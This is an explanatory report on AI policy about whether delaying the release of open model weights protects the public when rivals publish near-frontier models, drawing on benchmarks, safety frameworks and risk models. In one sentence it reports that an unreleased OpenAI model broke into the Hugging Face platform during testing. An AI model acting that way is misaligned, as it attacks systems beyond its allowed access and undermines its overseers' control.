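# Delaying the release of open AI weights when rivals publish near-frontier models

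## What a release lag is, and who publishes weights today

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which its developer can keep on its own servers or let anyone download. Some companies publish the weights on the day they introduce a model, some sell access first and publish the weights weeks or months later, and some never publish them. A release lag is the time a developer chooses to let pass between first offering a model and publishing its weights. The main argument for a lag is safety. While the weights stay private, the developer can watch how people use the model and cut off those who abuse it, and everyone else has time to prepare for what it can do. This argument is weaker when other companies publish models that are nearly as good.

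On 3 December 2026, the strongest model that anyone could download was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put it about three months behind the best models whose weights are not public. He used an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis that places models of different dates on one scale. Kimi scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1, from the US company Anthropic, had reached 93 days earlier, on 1 September. If a Western developer had introduced an equally strong model that day but withheld its weights for six months, until March 2027, the delay would have kept a model of that general strength out of public hands for about the first two months. Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, so anyone who wanted such a model could have used Kimi for the other four. The delay might still have limited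 access to a particular skill during those four months, such as breaking into computers, because two models with the same overall score can differ a good deal in individual skills.

### What publication changes

Weights are the product of training. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes them as the parameters that define a model's behaviour by adjusting how it prioritises different parts of its input. Producing them takes an enormous amount of computing, but anyone can download a copy once they are published. A model has open weights if anyone can download, run and modify its parameters, whatever the licence and whether or not the developer also publishes its data and code. Open source, strictly defined, also requires the complete code, training data and methods, as Reuters explained in *OpenAI plans to release open-weight language model in coming months* (2025).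 Hardly any large model meets this stricter standard. A survey of sixteen notable open releases in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found none that gave the account of its training data required by the Open Source Initiative's definition.

A closed model is one that people can access only through its developer's service or through hosts the developer has approved. The frontier means the most capable models publicly available at a given date, which excludes models that laboratories have built but not released. Raschka cautions that the labs' private models may have reached the scores in his figures earlier.

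The largest change when a developer publishes a model's weights is that it can no longer withdraw the model. In June 2026 Anthropic disabled its most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for all users after a US export control order, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *OpenAI launching most advanced GPT model after delaying release* (2026). A company that can disable a closed model in an afternoon has no way to disable weights that thousands of people have already copied.

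Publishing weights also ends monitoring, because a host can't see what someone does with a downloaded model on a private machine. When a company hosts a model, it sees the requests that come in and can refuse them, investigate patterns or ban accounts. OpenAI relies on measures of this general kind for its strongest models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) says that GPT-6 Astra is the company's first model to meet its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The company therefore required stronger safeguards for it.

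Released weights do keep one kind of safeguard, the refusals that a developer trains into the model. Özcan and colleagues argue that these do not last long, because users can fine-tune the model (train it a little further on new data) with minimal cost and effort. They add that well-meaning users can weaken the safety training by accident, and that standard tests often miss this. Licences are a weak substitute. Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged use of Meta's open models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence forbade.

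Customers value the same features of open weights that worry safety researchers. Amazon (2026) reports that its customers want open weights so that they can run a model on their own hardware or adapt it with their own data. A user with a copy can also keep running the model through a sudden shutdown like Anthropic's in June. However, most people lack the hardware to run the largest open models themselves. Moonshot describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as a three-trillion-parameter-class model, which is far beyond an ordinary computer. Meta's open model of October 2026, with 816 billion parameters, runs at home on two top-end Apple desktops, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Most people will instead use such models through independent hosting companies, of which Meta names seven. Those hosts can monitor their customers too, but each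 decides how closely, and a customer who dislikes one host's rules can move to another.

### Ways of releasing a model

News reports often confuse a release lag with other ways of releasing a model. The simplest alternative is to publish the weights the same day, as Amazon did when it introduced its model Ergo on 1 December 2026. Moonshot opened Kimi K3.1 Pro to paying users on 23 October and promised on its Kimi blog to publish the full weights by 4 November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed that it did, making the release lag twelve days.

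Staged hosted access also involves waiting, but the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and lets more people use the model step by step. OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 in June 2026 at the US government's request and opened it to the public on 9 July. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval*, called it the first US frontier model to clear a government access process. A release lag instead delays when people can get their own copy of the weights, which the developer can't take back the way it can withdraw hosted access.

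Permanent closure means the developer never publishes the weights. Outsiders may be unable to tell this apart from a long release lag unless the company has named a release date, as Moonshot did and most Western developers have not.

The published weights may differ from those of the model that people first used. Muse Spark Open is a version of Muse Spark 1.2 (PyTorch, *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights*, 2026), but Meta gave it additional safety training because it was going to be open. Moonshot cut hacking data before it published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). A developer can use a release lag to make such changes, and the benefit of waiting then comes from the changed model and does not depend on what rivals have published in the meantime.

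### The developers

Ten companies, six American and four Chinese, come up often in the debate. Their practices in autumn 2026, or the latest clear examples of them, are described below.

- Anthropic offers its Claude models, including Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, only as closed models.
- OpenAI keeps its GPT-6 models closed. It published two smaller open models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025, but OpenAI's own list of releases from July to early November 2026 contains no open-weight model.
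- Google keeps its main Gemini models closed and has published a separate family of smaller open models, Gemma, since 2024.
- Meta publishes some of its Muse models and withholds the best. Muse Spark Open is available for download, while the more advanced Muse Wonder stays closed.
- Amazon joined the publishers with Ergo, the first open-weight model it developed itself, as Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) noted.
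- xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published the weights of Grok 2.5 in August 2025, when newer versions of Grok had already replaced it.
- DeepSeek published the weights of its main models throughout 2025, starting with the reasoning model R1 in January.
- Alibaba publishes many of its Qwen models, among them the recent and popular Qwen3.8-27B, but kept its largest model of 2025, Qwen3-Max, closed.
- Moonshot publishes its flagship, Kimi, after a short period of hosted access.
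- Z.ai publishes the GLM models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a research institute's running collection of findings, has GLM-5.3 as the top open model on its index of cyberattack skills in October 2026.

The split between a closed West and an open China holds only roughly. Alibaba, like Meta, has withheld a flagship model. France's Mistral has published the trillion-parameter Large 4, and the chipmaker Nvidia publishes a family of models called Nemotron. American companies also disagree publicly about open weights. In July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other signatories signed an open letter defending them, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*). However, closed models held the first four places in Mozilla's snapshot of one leading index on 1 September 2026, and open models held the next four.

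The supply of Chinese open weights is not guaranteed either. ChinaTechNews.com's July report also mentions meetings between Chinese authorities and leading technology firms about restricting overseas access to the country's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. Nobody can publish weights to one country only, so restricting a model this way would presumably mean not publishing its weights at all. Delaying a Western release would then protect more than it does today.

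### From Llama to the releases of late 2026

Meta began the current line of large open models. It gave the first Llama to researchers in February 2023, and the weights leaked within weeks. That July, it published Llama 2 for general and commercial use. By July 2024, its Llama 3.1 405B was close behind the best closed models. The strongest open-weight models were then American, and Meta was the main rival that a Western developer had to consider when thinking about delaying a release.

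DeepSeek-R1 changed that in January 2025. Özcan and colleagues describe it as comparable to the closed model OpenAI had announced at about the same time. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon conceded that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" over openness (Fortune, 2025). That August, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open language models since GPT-2 in 2019, but kept its most advanced work closed.

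Releases sped up again in the second half of 2026. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, and Meta released Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter derivative of Muse Spark, in August. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban on open weights over the summer and decided against it. In early October, the New York company Reflection AI unveiled its first open model, Beam. *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam* (Forlini, 2026) presented it as a possible American answer to China. *The West's open-source AI race kicks into high gear* (Capelouto, 2026) counted several Western firms that had released open models within a single week. Muse Spark Open followed on 15 October, Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November and Ergo on 1 December.

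Willison (2026) wrote in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model scored higher against the frontier than any previous open or soon-to-be-open model. The best American open model by Raschka's measure, Ergo, was about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### Two claims about delay

One criticism of release lags is that a delay protects no one, because a determined user will use a rival's model instead. Özcan and colleagues favour caution about publishing, but they concede that one company can freely publish, with minimal evaluation, the kind of model that another considers too dangerous to open. On this view, waiting disadvantages the developer and leaves the public facing the same risks as before.

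The second claim is that delay cedes the open ecosystem, meaning the tools, products and derivative models that people build around available weights. OpenAI argued in *Open weights and AI for all*, a statement supporting its own open models, that the country whose models spread most widely shapes the standards others follow. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Alexandr Wang of Meta wants open AI to remain centred in the United States and would be glad to see developers in China build on Muse Spark Open. *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) warns that the American bet on frontier models may be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. Amazon told reporters that customers had asked specifically for an open-weight model from a US provider (Mzekandaba, 2026, *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo*).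 OpenAI, Meta and Amazon all had a product to promote, so their statements are better evidence of what they believe will persuade customers and governments than of where developers would go during a delay.

Neither company acts as if the first claim were wholly true. Wang also told reporters that Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons, and OpenAI has kept GPT-6 Astra on its own servers. Commercial motives could explain both decisions just as well, since a company that gives away its best model has less to sell.

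An email disclosed in the lawsuit *Musk v. Altman* suggests that the two claims may be connected. In October 2022 Altman proposed to OpenAI's board that the company release a model of roughly GPT-3's ability that could run on consumer hardware, and do it before Stability or another rival did. He expected the release to discourage rivals from publishing models of similar strength and to make it harder for newcomers to raise money (email reproduced in Willison, 2026). If Altman was right, what rivals publish depends partly on what the leaders publish, and a developer that holds back makes a rival's release more likely. But an email about plans is weak evidence, and Chinese companies with their own funding and reasons to publish may not respond to American releases in this way.

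Either claim could be true without the other. The first is false if a delayed model is well ahead of every open one in some dangerous skill for part of the delay, and someone uses that time to fix what the model could attack. The second is false if people choose open models mainly for price or size, or if they come back once the better weights are released. Both claims are stronger when rivals catch up faster, because there is less time to protect anything and users have a good substitute.

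## When one developer's delay can postpone public access

How long a release delay postpones public access depends on when another developer publishes an equally capable model. For a given level of ability, such as a score on a general index or a certain skill at finding software flaws, the public gets open weights on the day the first developer publishes them. Let *a* be the date on which one developer could publish, *d* the number of days it decides to wait, and *R* the date on which the first rival publishes weights at the same level.

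If the developer doesn't wait, public access begins on *a* or *R*, whichever is earlier. If it waits, access begins on *a* + *d* or *R*, whichever is earlier. The delay therefore postpones access by

min(*a* + *d*, *R*) − min(*a*, *R*).

When *a* is earlier than *R*, this equals min(*d*, *R* − *a*). The difference *R* − *a* is the developer's lead over open rivals, so a delay postpones access by its own length or by the lead, whichever is shorter. When the rival publishes first, both terms equal *R* and the delay does not postpone access.

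Suppose a developer is 93 days ahead of every open rival and waits 180 days to release its weights. For the first 93 days, nobody can download a model that good. Then a rival publishes one, and for the remaining 87 days the developer is withholding only its own version of something people can already get. Waiting 93 days would have given the same protection.

The figure of 93 days matches the gap Raschka measured on 3 December between Kimi K3.1 Pro and the closed frontier. That gap grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model, so it doesn't measure any closed model's lead. Claude Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September, and Kimi's weights came out 64 days later, on 4 November. If Anthropic could have published weights at Kimi's level on 1 September and had waited 180 days, it would have postponed public access to that level by 64 days. Fable 5.1's own lead may have been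 longer, because Raschka looks for the first closed model that matched or exceeded the open one, and Fable 5.1 may have been somewhat better than Kimi. By the same method, the wait was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 days for Kimi K3.

Amazon's Ergo had no lead when Amazon published its weights on 1 December. It scored 323 on the index Raschka used, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337, had already been available for 27 days. Judged by that index, Amazon could have waited longer without postponing public access to a model as capable as Ergo.

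| Case | Lead over the first open rival | Delay | Postponement of public access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical leader, short delay | 93 days | 30 days | 30 days |
| Hypothetical leader, long delay | 93 days | 180 days | 93 days |
| First closed model at Kimi K3.1 Pro's level | 64 days | 180 days | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | None (27 days behind) | Any | 0 days |

In practice a developer has to choose *d* without knowing *R*. An extra day of waiting postpones access only if no rival has published by then, so on average it adds a fraction of a day equal to the probability that none has. Suppose a rival is equally likely to publish on any day in the next 180. A 90-day delay then postpones access by 67.5 days on average, and a 180-day delay by 90 days. The second 90 days add only 22.5 days of postponement, although users who want this developer's weights wait the full 90. The developer could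 avoid most of the waiting that doesn't postpone access by promising to publish after 180 days or when a rival publishes an equal model, whichever comes first. Access would be postponed by the same amount, but someone would have to judge when a rival's model is equal.

Several developers can postpone public access for longer than one can alone. For example, company A might be able to publish today, company B in 30 days and the next rival in 120. If only A waits 180 days, the public gets access in 30 days, when B publishes. If A and B both wait 180 days, the public gets access in 120 days, when the next rival publishes. A's delay therefore postpones access four times as long if B also waits. If A published today, B's delay would have no effect.

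### Loosening the assumptions

So far *R* has not depended on what the leader does, but the leader's own release may help rivals publish sooner at the next level up. Their engineers can fine-tune the published weights, examine how the model works and read any accompanying technical report. If each day of delay at one level set rivals back by half a day at the next, a 90-day delay could postpone access to the next level by up to 45 days, in addition to however long it postponed access to the first. The effect is smaller if rivals can learn nearly as much from a closed model, for example by distilling it through hosted access. If Altman was right in 2022 that a release discourages rivals, holding back could even make *R* earlier.

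Because models with the same index score can differ in one dangerous skill, each skill has its own *R*. A developer might be 60 days ahead in general ability and 200 days ahead in biology. A 180-day delay would then postpone public access to the general ability by 60 days and to the biological skill by the full 180. The result for Ergo holds only for the index, since Ergo may be better than Kimi at a particular task. Moonshot cut hacking data before it published Kimi's weights, so the date Kimi matched a closed model's overall score is a poor guide to when the public got equal hacking ability.

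The cost of running a model also matters, since most people can use Kimi K3.1 Pro only through a hosting company that may monitor them. Suppose a Western developer had a model as good as Kimi at some dangerous task but small enough to run on a laptop. According to the formula, delaying its release would achieve nothing, because Kimi came out first. Yet the delay could still keep the capability from people who can't afford to run Kimi privately. Setting *R* separately for each kind of user is more accurate, with an early date for governments and well-funded criminal groups and a later one for a person working alone. A small model deserves more caution than its rank on an index suggests.

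Finally, rivals may respond to the delay itself. If they copy it, *R* moves later. If they see customers waiting for the weights, they may hurry, and *R* moves earlier. For the developer with a 93-day lead and a 180-day delay, the postponement would rise to 153 days if rivals delayed their own releases by 60 days, and fall to 63 days if they published 30 days sooner. It is hard to guess which response is more likely, and the answer probably depends on whether a rival shares the developer's worries about misuse or publishes mainly to win users.

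### The least cautious developer decides

A group of developers may publish too early even if all of them want to act responsibly. Suppose ten developers independently consider whether a certain kind of model is safe to open. If nine decide that it isn't and one decides that it is, that one developer's release is enough to make such a model public.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, described this problem in general terms. In their model, *N* agents can each take a step that affects everyone, and each wants to take it only if it does more good than harm. Nobody knows the step's true value *V*. Each agent makes an estimate, equal to *V* plus a random error, and acts if the estimate is above zero. When *V* is negative, the probability that any one agent acts by mistake is

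*p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*),

where *F* is the cumulative distribution of the errors, meaning that *F*(*x*) is the chance that an error is no larger than *x*. The probability that at least one of them acts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and the step is mildly harmful (*V* = −1), a single agent acts by mistake about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one agent does so is about 50% with four agents and 82% with ten. This happens even though none of the agents is selfish or biased, because the most optimistic estimate determines whether anyone acts, and that estimate tends to be too high. The same problem in auctions is known as the winner's curse. The bidder who values an item most wins it, and has often overvalued it.

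One of Bostrom and colleagues' historical examples resembles the publication of weights. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each kept it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, believed the secrecy was harmful, so they pieced the mechanism together and printed it. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether that was a mistake. They judge Thomas Austin more harshly for releasing a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859, which many other people could have done but hadn't.

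As a remedy, they propose a "principle of conformity", which says that people in this position should be less ready to act alone than their own judgement suggests. People can follow it by sharing evidence and deliberating together, deferring to the group, or correcting their own estimates. In one version of the model, where the true value is also normally distributed around zero, an agent should act only if its estimate is above 0.54 when there are two agents, or above 1 when there are four. A developer following this advice would ask what it should believe about a release if every other capable developer had considered the same question and held back.

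The principle has critics. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply published online, argues that unilateral action has usually been beneficial, and points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their principle. Another reply, *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, objects to treating the curse as a flaw that affects every group of agents. That objection is compatible with the original paper, which also explains that sufficiently rational agents can correct for the curse without communicating. The model itself also shows an advantage of unilateral action, since a few overcautious agents can't prevent a good step when one willing agent is enough to take it.

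The model fits AI companies imperfectly. They have commercial reasons to publish or withhold, so the least cautious company may publish because it has more to gain, not because it misjudged the risk. Their risk estimates also aren't independent, because they read many of the same test results. Ten companies therefore give fewer than ten separate chances of a mistake, but if the tests are wrong, all ten may be wrong together. The argument also applies only to the first release at a given level of capability, because a developer that later holds back an equal model doesn't correct the first developer's mistake.

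### Measuring risk against what is already available

The marginal risk of a release is the risk it adds beyond that posed by models and tools already available. The formula above is a crude version of this idea, since it assigns no benefit to a delay once an equal model is public. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, describes two baselines for setting risk thresholds. Developers can compare a new model with what was possible at a fixed past date, or assess what it adds to current risk.

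OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy by which the company decides which models need strong safeguards before it deploys them, uses both a fixed baseline and a current one. A model reaches the "High" threshold for biology if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making known biological or chemical threats, compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. A rival's release in 2026 can't change that comparison. But when OpenAI's internal safety group decides whether the safeguards for such a model are good enough, it also considers the risk that other companies' models already create.

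Marginal-risk reasoning goes wrong when developers use it in turn, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose ten developers, one after another, each publish a model 5% more useful to an attacker than the best one already available. Each can truthfully report that it added only 5%, but after the tenth release attackers have a model 63% more useful than the one they started with, and no developer had to justify an increase of that size.

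A fixed baseline would catch the whole 63%, but as open models improve, more and more new ones will look dangerous by the standards of 2021, including some that add nothing to what anyone can already download. Withholding those has drawbacks and protects nobody. A developer could instead try to count the effect of its release on the next one, which would include the missing part of the risk. That requires knowing how far its release brings forward *R* at the next level, which is hard to measure.

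### Clauses that respond to a rival's release

OpenAI's framework also has a clause for the case in which a competitor is less careful. It applies if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" this, it "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" that it requires in that area, on three conditions:

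- OpenAI judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its own safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer" and shares information to support that claim.

The clause permits OpenAI to relax its safeguards but doesn't require it to. It covers both hosted models and open weights, although OpenAI names the release of weights as a change that can lead it to review an existing model again.

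Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause the week OpenAI published it. One possible worry is a downward spiral in which each company cites the other to justify weaker safeguards. The third condition rules out the simplest kind. If OpenAI relaxes its safeguards until they are just stricter than a rival's, a rival with the same clause can't cite OpenAI to relax further, because its own safeguards are already weaker. But the condition ties OpenAI's minimum to the least careful developer. When that developer has published open weights, the minimum is very low, since almost any monitored service is more protective. OpenAI is then limited mainly by the first condition, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that condition.

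The wording may soon change, because OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The company had found that its Astra model might be at the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and one of its unreleased models had broken into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during testing. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a replacement yet, and it was still applying the existing thresholds to Astra on 1 September. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to comply with Californian and European law, contains no clause about rivals.

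The risk thresholds in version 1.1 of Meta's Frontier AI Framework take availability into account, because they depend on how far a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of the catastrophic scenarios that Meta has identified. If a model reaches the critical threshold and Meta can't reduce the risk, Meta commits to stop developing it. But if a rival's open model already made the same attack possible, Meta could argue that its own model doesn't uniquely enable the attack and so falls below the threshold. OpenAI would have to announce that it was relaxing its safeguards because of a competitor, whereas Meta might reach a similar result within an ordinary risk assessment. Meta has also published an Advanced AI Scaling Framework, apparently as the successor to this document. Its second version adds potentially catastrophic outcomes that Meta wants to investigate but can't yet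 measure rigorously.

### What the extra time is for

Postponing access helps only if people use the time to prepare. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls this time an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. The buffer starts when people know what a new capability will let attackers do and ends when it becomes widely available to attackers. In that time, governments and companies can strengthen whatever attackers would target.

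Toner thinks that trying to keep dangerous capabilities out of reach forever would fail. Training the best model gets more expensive every year, but the cost of reproducing any fixed level of performance falls quickly. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. She compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking, until the authorities had to watch everyone who owned a large plot of land. Permanent restrictions on AI would likewise have to become more invasive over time, even as they became less effective.

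Toner does support temporary delays, and she values the current pattern, in which companies keep new frontier models private and open equivalents follow months or years later, because it lengthens the buffer. When she presses people who call for nonproliferation, many turn out to want something similar, such as delaying open releases of new capabilities by a year or two. But a single company that waited two years would have postponed public access by only roughly two to four months, because the leading open models in Raschka's examples arrived 64 to 130 days after the first closed model at their level.

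Better forecasting lengthens the buffer by starting it earlier. If tests show that a capability is coming, people can begin preparing before any developer has a finished model to withhold. Toner believed when she wrote the essay that this had already happened for models that help novices create known pathogens. This extra time doesn't depend on *R* − *a*. A rival that publishes early can still shorten the buffer, but it can't undo preparation already done.

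Two or three extra months help more against some threats than others. Toner's suggestions for cybersecurity include building the best available AI into defensive software and helping critical infrastructure operators change their practices. Companies can find and fix many software flaws in that time. Her suggestions for biosecurity include a universal flu vaccine, stockpiles of protective equipment and better disease monitoring, most of which would take years. She says she isn't an expert in either field and offers these as sketches. Still, they suggest that a short delay is easier to justify for a model that is good at hacking than for one that is good at biology, unless the developer's lead in biology is much longer.

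OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls a similar idea the "defender's window". The company wants governments and AI developers to give defenders advanced models before the same offensive abilities become widely available. OpenAI sells such models, so the proposal suits its business, but that doesn't make the reasoning wrong.

Toner acknowledges that the strategy could fail. AI might advance so fast that several new threats arrive at once, or infrastructure operators might be very slow to change. Someone might also discover a technique that suddenly makes models already released much better at hacking, which would eliminate the buffer because there would be no new weights to delay. Her argument covers only misuse by people, and she is much less hopeful that society could adapt in the same way to AI systems that escape human control.

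*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) makes a more systematic case for preparation. It traces harm through five steps: a developer creates a capability, the capability spreads, somebody uses it dangerously, an initial harm follows, and the harm has wider effects. Delaying a release affects the second step, while adaptation takes the spread of the capability as given and addresses the last three. In the paper's example, a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails that trick a company's employees into giving access to its systems. The company can hide its employees' contact details to make the attempt harder (avoidance), limit who can open sensitive files and train employees to recognise such emails (defence), and plant false documents so that stolen information is less useful (remedy). These measures work equally well whether the criminal's model came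 from the United States or China, and whether or not its developer delayed the release.

They expect controls on AI models to weaken as more organisations become able to build them. The computing used to train GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least an estimated $4.6 million, and two years later the company Mosaic offered the same performance for about a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing than GPT-3. Each new developer is another candidate to set *R* in the formula, so the first publication is likely to come earlier as their number grows. Controls also hinder good uses. Removing a model's knowledge of viruses makes it less useful to a terrorist, but also to a student or a scientist working on a disease.

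Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a complement to controls on models, much as flood defences complement cuts in carbon emissions. Adaptation could also make open release safer, since a society that can cope with a capability has less reason to restrict it. But adaptation rarely happens without deliberate effort. For example, fewer pedestrians die on British roads than in the past partly because governments set speed limits and ran safety campaigns. If nobody prepares while a developer delays releasing its weights, the delay only postpones the danger.

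## How far open models trail on general benchmarks

A developer's lead limits what it can achieve by delaying a release. Researchers usually estimate such leads from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks given to many models. In 2026, their estimates of the capability gap between the best open and closed models ranged from about two to ten months. The researchers used different tests and different methods of converting scores into months.

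### How many tests become one score

A single benchmark can't measure several years of progress, because new models all score close to 100% on old tests and older models score close to zero on new ones. Few models have results on all the same tests. Item response theory, a method developed for human exams, gets around both problems by estimating the difficulty of the tasks and the ability of the models together.

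CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, uses the simplest version. It assumes that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A model solves a task half the time when its ability equals the task's difficulty, about 73% of the time when its ability is one unit higher, and about 88% of the time when it is two units higher. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the recorded successes and failures. The method can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models took both tests.

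On CAISI's scale, every 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten. In CAISI's spring 2026 tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. This 460-point gap means GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times as high. If DeepSeek V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research institute Epoch AI, applies a similar idea to whole benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the framework, which makes no assumption about how fast models improve over time. The scale is arbitrary, set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and Epoch AI explains that only differences between scores are meaningful. When the index launched, a five-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling in the length of task a model could complete. The index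 combines dozens of benchmarks. Some of the scores come from outside leaderboards, and others, mainly for older tests, come from the models' developers.

All these scales represent general ability as a single quantity. A model that is excellent at mathematics but poor at long programming tasks gets a middling score, which doesn't accurately reflect its ability at either.

### Points, months back and months ahead

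The simplest measure of the gap is the difference in points on a given day. Researchers can also measure it in months, by finding how long ago a closed model first reached the best open model's current score. *how far behind are open models*, a 2026 analysis by the team that runs the coding test WeirdML, calls this the backward-looking gap. The forward-looking gap is how long open models will take to match today's best closed model, and nobody can measure it until one does.

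The backward-looking and forward-looking gaps can be very different on the same day. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, which scores 150.0 on Epoch AI's index. The best open model, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3, trailed by 5.2 points at 144.8. The first closed model to reach 144.8 had been OpenAI's o3, on 16 April, so the backward-looking gap was 113 days, or just under four months. The forward-looking gap was eight months, because no open model reached 150 until Z.ai released GLM-5.1 in April 2026.

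Dividing a gap in points by the frontier's rate of improvement gives the gap in months. Epoch AI found that the best scores have risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out, up from 6 points a year before that. At the newer rate, 5.2 points correspond to about four and a half months. A three-month gap used to mean about 1.5 points and now means about 3.5, so the same delay leaves users of open models further behind. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made the same point in *On Kimi K3*, writing that "the months are denser now".

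### Two to six months on the public indices

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open models had taken an average of 3.5 months to catch up at each score since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. Its headline rounded this to three months. The average gap was about 7 points, with an interval of 0 to 14. The gap closed temporarily in 2024, when Llama 3.1 405B matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but reopened when OpenAI released o1-mini that September. Epoch AI's 2024 estimate of about a year is now out of date.

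Epoch AI measured the gap again for 1 January to 28 May 2026 and found that open models trailed by an average of four months and 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11 points. This time, for each day, it took the best open model available and found the last date on which the closed frontier had not been significantly better. It tested significance by recalculating all the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and it counted the open model as having caught up with a closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations.

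This rule favors open models, because a model can count as caught up while its best estimate is still lower. If Epoch AI had required a higher estimate, the average lag would have been six months. That also fits the 8-point difference better, since the frontier takes about seven months to rise by 8 points.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described the gap as slightly wider than in October. That is weak evidence of a trend, because the two studies used different procedures and four months lies well within the first study's interval.

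Raschka found that several flagship open models were roughly two to six months behind closed models when their developers published the weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro had the shortest lag among his examples, at 64 days, and Amazon's Ergo had the longest, at 175. His figures come from the Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes as an item response theory estimate of general capability across the firm's tests. This is separate from the firm's better-known Intelligence Index, which currently combines nine tests but changes them between versions. On 3 December, the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 on the Progress Index, 31 points above Kimi and 45 above Ergo. These points are on a different scale from Epoch AI's.

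*How far behind is open-source AI?*, an online tracker by yaroslavvb (2026), applied one version of the Intelligence Index to models of all dates. It counts an open model only if it outscored every earlier open model, which 23 of 324 had done by 17 June 2026. The gap was widest in December 2024, when DeepSeek V3 was 9.8 months behind, and later shrank to between 2 and 3.5 months.

### Six to ten months on tests that include private ones

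CAISI has found larger gaps. It compares American with Chinese models rather than closed with open ones, but the Chinese models in its main evaluations have open weights. In December 2025, CAISI reported on Kimi K2 Thinking, then the most capable Chinese model. Kimi was close to GPT-5 on knowledge and mathematics, and slightly ahead on one mathematics test (93% to 92%). On SWE-Bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs, it scored 56%, compared with 63% for GPT-5 and 67% for Anthropic's older Opus 4.

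CAISI's best-known result concerns DeepSeek V4 Pro, released on 24 April 2026. CAISI ran nine benchmarks in five areas, weighted the areas equally, and concluded that the model performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. CAISI fitted its scale to 16 benchmarks and 35 models. In its own technical report, DeepSeek had rated the model level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old.

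CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) followed in July. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model when it came out in June, with overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier in December 2025. Z.ai had claimed a coding ability between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, which were at most two months old. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open model for coding but found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on a private programming test.

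The table gives the percentage scores from CAISI's two evaluations.

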